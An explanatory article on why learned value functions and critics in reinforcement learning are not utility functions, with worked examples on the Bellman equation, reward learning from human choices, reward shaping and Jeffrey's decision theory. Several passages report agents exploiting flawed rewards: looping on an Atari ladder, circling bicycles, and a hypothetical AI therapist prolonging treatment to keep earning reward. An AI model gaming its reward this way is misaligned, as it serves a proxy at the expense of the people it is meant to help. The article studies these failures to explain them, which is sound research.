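# Why learned value functions and critics are not utility functions

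## Reward, return, value and utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. In each situation, the program, or agent, picks an action and receives a number that records how well the step went. It then adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. Game engines, robot controllers and many language models were trained this way.

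Many of these agents contain a learned component that scores situations. Given a chess position, for instance, it returns a single number, higher for better positions. This score is a forecast of reward, so the component is different from the agent's utility function, which in economics and philosophy is the ranking of outcomes that an agent's choices serve. The forecast depends on what earns reward, how the world behaves and what the agent itself will do later, so it can change even if the goal has not. The difference matters most for an agent that can spend more time thinking before it acts. Some of the numbers inside such an agent will change as it thinks, and an account of what the agent is aiming at has to use one that stays the same.

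### Rewards and forecasts of reward

The reward is the number that a training process assigns to a step or an outcome. In chess it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step from now adds 8.1 to the return.

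The policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that gives the probability of each action in each state, a state being the situation the agent is in. Once there is a policy, one can ask how much return to expect from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, gives the two standard definitions, which in a shortened notation are:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s;\, \pi\,], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid s, a;\, \pi\,].$$

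The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The terms after the bar are taken as given. They are the present state s, the policy π that the agent follows and, in the second formula, the action a. V and Q are both value functions. V is the expected return from a state, and Q is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following π afterwards.

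In a small problem, a table can hold V, with one entry per state. Chess has far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to estimate V instead. The network output that gives this estimate is called the value head. The board-game program AlphaZero uses its value head inside a tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies. In an agent that also has a separately trained policy, the learned value estimate is called the critic. A value head or a critic can be wrong about V, because V depends on the policy and the world, not on the estimate.

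### The Bellman equation

V has a recursive structure. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possibilities. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a. The term $\gamma V^{\pi}(s')$ is the discounted value of the new state, which accounts for all later rewards. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the transition probability, the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the chance that the agent picks action a in state s.

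The reward function, the transition probabilities, the discount and the policy together determine the value of a state. The reward function describes what is worth having, and perhaps the discount does too, since it encodes a preference for sooner over later. The transition probabilities describe how the world works, and the policy describes how the agent behaves. The policy enters again at every later step, because $V^{\pi}(s')$ is defined by the same equation as $V^{\pi}(s)$.

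The textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions* describes a small grid world in which squares with the same reward have very different values. The grid has four columns and three rows, with one blocked square. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Every other square has a reward of −0.04. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each, and bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it was. There is no discounting. Under the best policy, the square to the left of the good exit has a value of 0.918, the starting corner 0.705, and the square below the bad exit 0.388, although all three have the same reward.

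We can check the highest of these values, 0.918, by hand. The agent moves right from the square beside the good exit. It gets out with probability 0.8, bumps into the wall and stays put with probability 0.1, and slips down to a square of value 0.660 with probability 0.1. The value of the starting square is therefore −0.04 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.918 + 0.1 × 0.660, which is 0.918 to three decimal places.

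Changing the reward changes the values and the best policy. If the penalty for each step is more than about 1.63, the agent's best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even the bad one. If the penalty is less than about 0.02, the best policy is to take no risks. In the squares next to the bad exit, the agent then walks into a wall repeatedly until a slip carries it somewhere safer.

### A prize behind a door

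A simpler example is enough for the other ingredients. An agent stands in front of a locked door. Behind it is either a prize, with a reward of 10, or nothing, with a reward of 0. The agent gets one try at the lock, and there is no discounting.

| What the agent has to go on | Reward for the prize | Value of trying the door |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a prize is 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Probability of a prize is 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
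| Probability is 0.8, but the agent fumbles the lock half the time | 10 | 4 |

The prize is worth 10 in every row. From the first row to the second, the agent learns something about the world. From the second to the third, the forecast starts to include something about the agent's own later behaviour.

If the agent can choose between the door and a sure reward of 5, it should take the 5 when it values the door at 3, try the door when that value rises to 8, and take the 5 again when the value falls to 4. A better description of these switches is that the agent's information changed while it continued to prefer 10 to 5 and 5 to 0. An observer who mistook the value for a utility would conclude that the agent's preferences had changed twice.

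Strictly speaking, the 3 and the 8 are values under a belief, since the prize is in fact either there or not. In *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis (2013) writes one value function for a policy in a known environment and another for a policy under a belief. The second averages the first over all the environments the agent considers possible. In the door example, a successful try is worth 10 in the environment with a prize and 0 in the one without. New evidence changes the weights in the average but not the 10 or the 0.

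### How a critic learns

Nobody gives the agent V, so it has to build an estimate from experience. One way is to wait for the result. The agent plays an episode to the end, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and moves its estimate for that state a little towards the total. The other way, bootstrapping, uses the critic's own later estimate as a stand-in for the result:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

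Here r is the reward for the step and α is a small step size. Suppose the critic scores the corridor leading to the door at 3. The agent walks down it and finds a light on behind the door, a state that the critic scores at 8. With α = 0.1, no discounting and no reward on the way, the estimate for the corridor rises from 3 to 3.5 before the agent has tried the lock. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out the general method, which learns from the difference between successive predictions. Older methods compared each prediction with the actual outcome, although Sutton pointed out that an early checkers program had already used a version of his method. When the critic is a neural network, the same difference is used to update its weights. In an agent with a separate actor, it usually trains the actor too, making an action more likely when the step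 turned out better than the critic had predicted.

Bootstrapping would be circular without rewards. If every reward r is zero and γ is below 1, the only solution to the Bellman equation is zero everywhere. Rewards tie the critic's estimates to something outside the critic. The field's standard textbook accordingly describes rewards as "primary" and values, which are predictions of rewards, as "secondary". It also observes that agents choose by their values, because a choice has to take account of what comes later. People probably often confuse value with utility because the number an agent consults when choosing looks like the number it cares about.

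### Utility and expected utility

The modern notion of a utility function goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that each outcome can then be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These numbers are unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

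Measuring these utilities involves probabilities. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. But an outcome's utility does not change when the outcome becomes more or less likely.

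Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, in 1954, did without them. In his framework an agent chooses between acts without knowing which state of the world obtains, and act and state together fix an outcome. ("State" here means the way the world is, including the parts hidden from the agent.) If preferences between acts satisfy Savage's conditions, they determine two separate functions, a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. The expected utility of an act is then

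$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i)\, U(A(S_i)),$$

where $A(S_i)$ is the outcome of act A in state $S_i$.

Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The outcomes are life on a boat without storm damage, life on a boat with storm damage, and life as usual at home. Suppose their utilities are 10, 0 and 6. Then moving aboard is the better choice only if the probability that the boat is seaworthy is above 0.6. A surveyor's report could raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and reverse the decision, but it would not change how bad storm damage is. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* makes this a requirement on any well-formed decision problem: the value of a consequence must not depend on the act and the state that bring it about.

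In reinforcement learning, the natural counterpart of an outcome is a whole history, from the first step to the last, and the natural counterpart of its utility is the return. The chapter *Making Complex Decisions* argues for this from the assumption that an agent which prefers one future to another starting tomorrow would also prefer it starting today. Under that assumption, according to the chapter, the only coherent ways to assign utilities to sequences of states are plain sums of rewards and discounted sums. V is the average of such sums over the histories that might follow, which makes it an expected utility.

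Dimitrakakis uses U for the discounted sum of rewards and accurately defines V as the expected utility of a policy from a given state. *Making Complex Decisions* uses "utility" more loosely. It assigns utility to histories, then writes the expectation over histories as U(s) and calls this "the utility function" too. It notes that U(s) and the reward R(s) are "quite different quantities", but a reader who skips the definitions could easily conclude that a value function is a utility function. In the door example, 3, 8 and 4 are expected utilities, and the utility of the prize is 10.

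Confusing value with reward can have practical consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a common way of learning a reward function from choices can, under certain conditions, treat value as reward. In some theories, most notably Richard Jeffrey's, utility itself depends on beliefs, so anyone who holds such a theory will want to distinguish value from utility in a different way.

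### Three tests for a fixed objective

Suppose an agent can think for longer before it acts, and we want to say what the extra thinking is for. Some number or rule in the agent or its training process would have to serve as the objective while it thinks. The obvious candidates are the reward, the critic and the policy. A suitable candidate should pass three tests.

1. The learning test: it should not change when the agent learns facts.
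2. The error test: it should give the agent's estimates something to be right or wrong about.
3. The computation test: it should be what more computation moves the agent's choices towards.

The learning test matters because thinking is largely finding things out. An agent that searches deeper into a chess position discovers that a promising attack fails. If its objective shifted with each discovery, it would have no constant standard by which to judge its later plan better than its earlier one. The reward for the prize passes this test, but the value of the door does not. Freezing the critic so that the door always scores 3 would not solve the problem, because the score would preserve an old belief about the door along with the reward for the prize. The agent would go on taking the sure 5 even after learning that the prize is very probably there.

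An agent has a reason to reconsider a critic's score only if the score can be wrong. If trying the door yields a reward of 10 eight times out of ten and nothing otherwise, the expected return is 8. A critic that scores the door at 3 is then off by 5, and the agent can gain by correcting it. But if the agent took the critic's current score as its final standard, the score could never be wrong by that standard, and the agent would have no grounds for revising it, however much time it had.

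The computation test concerns the direction of revisions. In the grid world, value iteration starts with a score of zero for every square and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, assuming the best available action each time. The score of the square beside the good exit goes from 0 to −0.04, then to 0.752, then to about 0.827, and finally settles at 0.918. The rewards stay at −0.04, +1 and −1 throughout, and the resulting policy earns the most reward on average. More computation has moved the agent towards choices that earn more reward. If an agent's objective were instead to act exactly as its present policy acts, that objective could be perfectly stable, but more computation could not improve the agent's choices, because the policy already determines them.

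Value iteration starts from the true transition probabilities, which few real agents have. An agent with a mistaken model of the world can converge on the wrong choice no matter how long it computes. Passing the tests also shows only that something could serve as a fixed objective. Whether training on a reward produces an agent that pursues that reward is a separate, empirical question.

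## A three-state example of what happens when value is used as reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, constructs a problem in which using value as reward leads to the worst possible result. Using value this way may seem harmless, because a value function already takes account of all future reward. It may even seem helpful, because the agent would collect something at each promising stage instead of waiting for the final result. The problem has only three states and two actions, so we can work out every number by hand.

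### The problem and its best policy

The example has a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward M. The actions are "move" and "stay". In the common state, moving takes the agent to the means with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the means, moving always leads to the end. Staying keeps the agent in the common state or at the means, but from the end either action returns it to the common state.

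The problem runs forever, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy rank policies by their average reward per step. Suppose M = 100 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the means state and one in the end state. A round averages 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. No policy does better. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0. The worst policy is to go to the means state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

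Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless future is infinite, so we use relative values instead. A state's relative value is the expected sum of future rewards, each minus the average reward of 0.97, under the best policy. Only differences between states matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. In the end state, the agent collects 100, which is 99.03 above the average, and returns to the common state, so the end state is worth 99.03. In the means state, the agent gets −1, which is 1.97 below the average, and moves to the end state, so the means state is worth 99.03 − 1.97 = 97.06.

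The means has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value. This is correct because an agent at the means has already finished the long wait and is one step away from a reward of 100.

### Paying the agent in value

Now suppose a designer uses these values, 0, 97.06 and 99.03, as the rewards. The table gives the average reward per step for three policies. The last column is for a reward made up of 97% of the true reward and 3% of the value.

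| Policy | True reward | Value used as reward | 97% reward, 3% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises value in this way goes to the means state and stays there forever. Its true reward there is −1 per step, so it would have done better never to leave the common state. The 97.06 was a forecast of a reward that the agent would collect once, on the next step, but when that forecast is used as the reward, the agent receives it again on every step it stays.

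The agent chooses the right action if it uses the same numbers for one-step lookahead, adding the reward for the present step to the value of the next state. At the means, moving scores −1 + 99.03 = 98.03 and staying scores −1 + 97.06 = 96.06, so the agent moves. In the common state, moving scores 0.01 × 97.06 = 0.97 and staying scores 0, so it moves again. The estimates were correct, but an agent that receives value as reward adds it up over time, whereas lookahead counts it once, as a stand-in for everything after the present step.

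The second agent does worse when it plans further ahead. If it considers only the next state, it leaves the means, because 99.03 is more than 97.06. If it looks two steps ahead, its best plan is to wait once and then move, for a total of 196.09. After waiting, it faces the same choice, makes the same plan and waits again. A value function used as the objective therefore fails the computation test.

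### How little value it takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say that a reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, up to a choice of zero point and unit, it is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

Here $V_*$ is the relative value under the best policy, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, the agent's behaviour flips at a β of just over 2%. At exactly 2%, always moving still does better, by 0.99 to 0.96.

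The tipping point is roughly 1/M + ε when M is large and ε is small. For staying at the means to be attractive, the share of value has to exceed the penalty of 1 by more than the average reward from going round, which is about εM. Since the means has a value of about M, a share of 1/M + ε is enough. Raising M to 1,000 and lowering ε to 1/1,000 brings the tipping point down to about 0.2%.

The paper's first theorem shows that, in this example, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the conflated reward earns a true reward of −1 a step, however slight the conflation. The proof's margins are generous. For β = 0.03 it requires M above 10,000, although the table shows the same failure at M = 100.

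### Rewards learned from human choices

A value function is more likely to be used as the reward by accident, through reward learning, than by a designer's deliberate choice. In reward learning, a program infers a reward function from people's choices. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant can't distinguish these cases, it has no basis for deciding whether to look for a healthier ice cream.

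In the usual procedure, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the person adds up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return, and is more likely to pick a clip the more its partial return exceeds the other's. But people also consider the state in which a clip ends. A chess player comparing two sequences of moves will judge the final positions by who is likely to win from there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy model such a person as adding the value of the last state to the rewards before it, a sum called the bootstrapped return.

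Their second theorem covers the case where the person chooses by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states directly or through a chain, and the data are unlimited, then the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state problem, suppose one clip stays at the means and another goes from the means to the end. The end's value is 1.97 higher, so under the model the person picks the second clip about 88% of the time. To match that rate, the learner must give the end a reward 1.97 higher than that of the means, although the true gap is 101. Comparisons from the common state similarly lead the learner to give the means a reward 97 higher than that of the common state, when its true reward is 1 lower.

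The proof does not require the person's values to be correct, so the learned reward would also reflect any false beliefs the person has about the world.

The third theorem shows that, in the three-state problem, an agent trained on a reward learned in this way from accurate values ends up at −1 per step. At ε = 1/100, this happens for any M above about 1.01, which is only slightly more than the M of 1 above which the trip to the end is worth making. With longer clips, the learner recovers a blend of reward and value, which according to the paper still leads to severe misalignment.

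### How far the example generalises

The first theorem covers only this problem, and the paper leaves a more general result to future work. It predicts similar trouble when some high-reward states are hard to revisit and some high-value states with well below average reward are easy to revisit. The grid world of the previous section seems to meet both conditions. Its good exit gives its reward once, while the agent can stay nearby indefinitely for a reward of −0.04 per step. An agent rewarded with the value of its square on every step would have a strong incentive to stay nearby instead of taking the exit.

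Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. Their evidence from practice comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A recording shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests conflation but does not rule out other faults in the learned function. In *Private Eye*, an agent shuttled back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. The paper identifies a second fault in this case, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

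The paper's other cases are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned a reward for getting the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave and the reward would stop, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. These cases make the mechanism plausible outside games, but they aren't evidence of how often it occurs.

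### Choices that separate goals from beliefs

A better model of the person might solve the problem if the learner's current model is at fault. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that the learner should assume the person scores each clip by its bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards of every step to the value of the last state. The learner then fits both a reward function and a value function to the person's choices. It can tell the two apart because when two clips end in the same state, the values cancel and the choice depends only on reward.

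A test of the idea used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so placed a high value on all the corners. The two made different choices between clips, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 on every other square. Larger values slowed the learning, and clips that ended in the same state sped it up.

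This resembles Savage's separation of probability from utility, as Marklund and Van Roy point out. The method also depends on people choosing in the way it assumes, which the simulated people were built to do. If people instead judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one, and have false beliefs about the world, the method can again return a reward that contains those beliefs. It still works for people who choose by partial return, because that is the special case in which every value is zero.

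### Why differences of value are harmless

Designers often add rewards for progress, because an agent that receives nothing until the end learns slowly. This practice, called reward shaping, can produce the same kind of loop. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides give the example of a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for driving towards a goal but not penalised for driving away, and it rode in circles. In the slides' simplified version, every step gives a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

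Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for going from s to s′ the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it reaches a state of higher potential and has to pay the gain back when it leaves. With discounting, the bonuses along any endless path from a state $s_0$ add up to the same amount, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

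$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions cannot change this total. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The result also holds without discounting for tasks that are certain to end, if the final state has a potential of 0. Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward preserves the best actions in every environment.

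The value function can serve as the potential. In the three-state problem, which has no discounting, the agent then gets a bonus of 97.06 for reaching the means and 1.97 for going on to the end, and loses 99.03 when it returns to the common state, so the bonuses for a full round sum to zero. Staying at the means brings no bonus, so the reward for staying is still −1 a step. With the bonuses, the expected reward for moving is 0.97 in both the common state and the means, which is more than the agent gets for staying in either. An agent that considered only its next reward would therefore choose correctly.

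Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that a learner given these bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but uses the potentials as its initial estimates. This also explains why the bonuses are safe, because experience can correct a potential as it would a first guess about value, but it cannot correct a value function that has replaced the reward. In practice, this safety may matter more than speed. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster but were much less sensitive to their scale.

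### Mistaking advantage for reward

The optimal advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the three-state problem, it is 0 for moving, −0.97 for staying in the common state and −1.97 for staying at the means. These are the shaped rewards from the previous example minus the average of 0.97, so an agent that treats them as its reward still behaves correctly.

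*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people's choices between clips reflect advantage better than partial return. A learner that assumes the choices reflect partial return would then learn the advantage and treat it as the reward. If it learned the advantage exactly, the best policies would stay the same.

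However, a learned advantage is never exact, and choices between clips of equal length can't be used to tell whether all of its values are too high or too low by the same amount. If they are too high, the agent may find a loop that gives a small positive reward on each circuit and never finish its task. If they are too low, it may rush to finish a task that it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned function as a reward with simply taking the action it scored highest. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which use did better. They conclude that mistaking the advantage for a reward does less damage than one might expect, but that taking the highest-scoring action is simpler and preferable.

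They apply the same reasoning to early chat models such as ChatGPT, whose developers trained them to maximise a learned score for each reply separately. Because the scores aren't summed across replies, the model behaves the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if developers summed the scores over a whole conversation, because a constant error in the score could then reward the model for prolonging the conversation or cutting it short.

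## Jeffrey's decision theory, where utility itself depends on beliefs

So far, the case against treating a value function as a utility function has relied on defining a utility function as one that ranks outcomes regardless of how likely they are. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does without such a function. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey assigned a single number, called desirability, to every proposition an agent can consider, from "it will rain" to "I will try the door". These numbers change with the agent's beliefs, and a rational agent can choose using desirabilities alone. If an agent needs no other utility, a critic's scores could be the agent's utilities even though they depend on beliefs.

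### Desirability as an average

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the rule for two propositions A and B that cannot both be true:

$$Des(A \text{ or } B) = Des(A)\,P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) + Des(B)\,P(B \mid A \text{ or } B)$$

For the agent at the locked door, the probability of a prize worth 10 is 0.8, and the agent fumbles the lock half the time. With probability 0.4, the prize is there and the lock opens. Every other outcome of trying the door is worth 0, so the desirability of trying is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

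Grouping the cases differently gives the same answer. If the prize is there, trying is worth 5 rather than 10 because the lock may not open, and 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the lock opens, trying is worth 8 rather than 10 because the prize may not be there, and 0.5 × 8 = 4. The 5 and the 8 are averages, but the rule uses them in the same way as the 10.

A value function has the same form. If w stands for a fully specified way the world could be, and h for a whole history with return G(h), then

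$$Des(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,Des(w), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s;\, \pi)\,G(h).$$

Let A be the proposition that the agent is in state s and follows the policy π from now on. If the desirability of a history is its return, the two formulas give the same number. The Bellman equation is the averaging rule applied one step at a time.

Jeffrey usually set the desirability of a tautology, such as "the door is locked or it isn't", to zero. A tautology is never news, so on this scale a proposition's desirability measures how welcome the news of it would be. An agent in state s expects a return of V(s). If it learns that it will take action a, it expects Q(s,a) instead. The action's desirability on Jeffrey's scale is therefore Q(s,a) − V(s), which is its advantage.

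### A utility with nothing underneath

In the standard version of the theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the central theorem, every desirability is an average of further desirabilities, so there is no bottom level that could count as the real utility. The theory's propositions form an atomless algebra, which means that every proposition the agent considers possible divides into more specific ones. "The agent gets the prize" divides into getting it in the morning and getting it later, and each of these divides again. The agent can still rank all its options consistently.

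*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the Jeffrey-Bolker framework over Savage's as a model of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. A Jeffrey-Bolker agent ranks only propositions it thinks possible, which can include propositions about its own choices.

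Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, applied the framework to reinforcement learning in an online exchange about agents that choose plans by a learned value function. His correspondent had compared the value function to a utility function and the reward to an outside editor that occasionally revises that function. Demski suggested reading the value function as expected utility in the Jeffrey-Bolker sense. On this reading, a state's score is the expected utility of the event that the agent ends up in that state, and we don't need to assume an underlying utility function.

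Demski added the condition that the values have converged. Until then, a critic's scores can break the averaging rule. Suppose the corridor is equally likely to lead to a lit door, scored at 8, or a dark one, scored at 2, but the critic scores the corridor at 3. The average is 5, so these scores are not desirabilities. Either raising the corridor to 5 or lowering the lit door to 4 would make them consistent. The averaging rule doesn't determine which correction is right, so the agent has to learn that from the rewards at the door.

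Demski's test of whether a value function is aligned with the objective that trained it also depends on something outside the function. The function must reliably predict the value of events well, and it must never be catastrophically wrong, or only with very low probability. Being right on average is not enough. A critic that scores 999 plans accurately but gives a high score to a disastrous one would fail the test, and an agent that searches for high-scoring plans might well find that one. In Demski's rough formal version, the learned function must be closer to the true value function than any altered version with catastrophic consequences is.

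His correspondent doubted that accuracy was quite the right standard. If the agent does nothing whenever its best option scores below zero, it may be enough for every catastrophic action to score below zero, even if the scores are otherwise inaccurate. On either standard, the critic's scores can still be wrong.

### One set of preferences, many splits

Bolker's theorem shows that a Jeffrey agent's preferences, if suitable, can be represented by a probability and a desirability. In general, many different pairs fit equally well, so an observer can't extract a unique, separate utility function from the preferences alone. For example, suppose a door has a prize, nothing or a trap behind it. The table gives two descriptions of the same agent, with the desirability of a tautology set to 0 in both.

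| Proposition | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | 1/4 | 6 | 3/8 | 4 |
| Prize or nothing | 3/4 | 2 | 7/8 | 1.71 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Prize or trap | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Nothing or trap | 3/4 | −2 | 5/8 | −2.4 |
| Trap | 1/4 | −6 | 1/8 | −12 |

In the first description, the agent thinks the prize and the trap are equally likely, and the trap is as bad as the prize is good. In the second, it thinks the prize is three times as likely as the trap, and the trap is three times as bad as the prize is good. Both descriptions rank the propositions in the same order, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences among them which description is correct.

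The two descriptions agree because the product of probability and desirability is the same in each row. The general recipe, leaving aside the choice of unit, is

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,[1 + c\,Des(A)], \qquad Des'(A) = \frac{Des(A)}{1 + c\,Des(A)},$$

where c is 1/12 in the example. Any c will do as long as 1 + c Des(A) is positive for every proposition. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, only c = 0 qualifies, and the split is unique.

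Another way to get a unique split is to ask about beliefs directly. In the example, asking whether the agent thinks the prize is more likely than the trap is enough. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite a general result that two probability functions on an infinite domain are identical if they order all its propositions in the same way. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* derives a unique probability function from preferences alone, but the agent has to rank conditionals, which are propositions of the form "if A, then B". All of these remedies need more than the basic Jeffrey-Bolker preferences.

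Savage's theory avoids the problem only if we fix which outcomes count as equally good in every state of the world. It then yields one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, one utility function. Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar if Smith wins an election and getting a dollar if Jones wins. A dollar will buy one euro if Smith wins and two if Jones wins. If a dollar is equally valuable to the agent whoever wins, the agent must think the candidates equally likely to win. If a euro is equally valuable whoever wins, a dollar is worth twice as much when Jones wins, so the agent must give Smith a probability of 2/3 and Jones 1/3.

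A utility that varies with the state in this way is called state-dependent. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's axioms allow such utilities, and that infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences. It concludes that no test could show that the probabilities in Savage's model are the agent's actual beliefs. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, prove that a unique state-dependent utility can be recovered, but the agent has to consider hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world.

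The agent may still have definite beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences and still differ psychologically. In reinforcement learning, the designer can also look beyond the agent's choices and usually read the reward function in the training code. But a critic's score for one state is even less informative than a full set of preferences, because a score of 4 for the door could mean a prize of 10 with probability 0.4 or a prize of 5 with probability 0.8.

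### Small worlds

Savage recognised a further difficulty, which he discussed in terms of small worlds. Any decision problem that a person can write down leaves out most of the world, so its outcomes are gambles in some larger problem. In the example of the boat that may not be seaworthy, life aboard without storm damage had a utility of 10. That life could be lonely or sociable, so the 10 is an average over these possibilities. If the person learns that the neighbours at the mooring are dreadful, the 10 may fall to 7, although the person's wants have not changed.

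Enlarging a decision problem can also change the probabilities that Savage's method assigns. Schervish and colleagues show that this is another case of the currency problem, because the small and large problems treat different acts as having a constant outcome.

Small worlds give the Jeffrey view some of its strongest support. If every outcome is a gamble when described in enough detail, the line between utility and expected utility depends on how much detail the modeller included. Within a game of chess, a win has a reward of +1 and nothing remains to be estimated. But for the chess engine's developers, the same win might be a gamble on how many copies they will sell.

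### Values outside the reward and the critic

Two philosophers have questioned, from different directions, whether a reward function or a value function can capture what an agent values.

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values lie partly in how they divide up their options. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the dietary laws, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds, but when he buys windows, he compares single with double panes, although he knows that the coating matters far more to birds. Aronowitz considers Hamza ambivalent, and thinks he could resolve this by changing either how he divides up his options or his explicit values. The usual view is that he values birds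 and frames the decision badly.

Aronowitz's evidence that people's divisions do not simply follow from their current goals comes mainly from studies of how people break up events. In one, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at a change of direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. This shows that divisions have sources other than current reward. The further claim that divisions are part of what a person values is philosophical, and Aronowitz says she is unsure whether her verdict in a case of this kind is intuitive.

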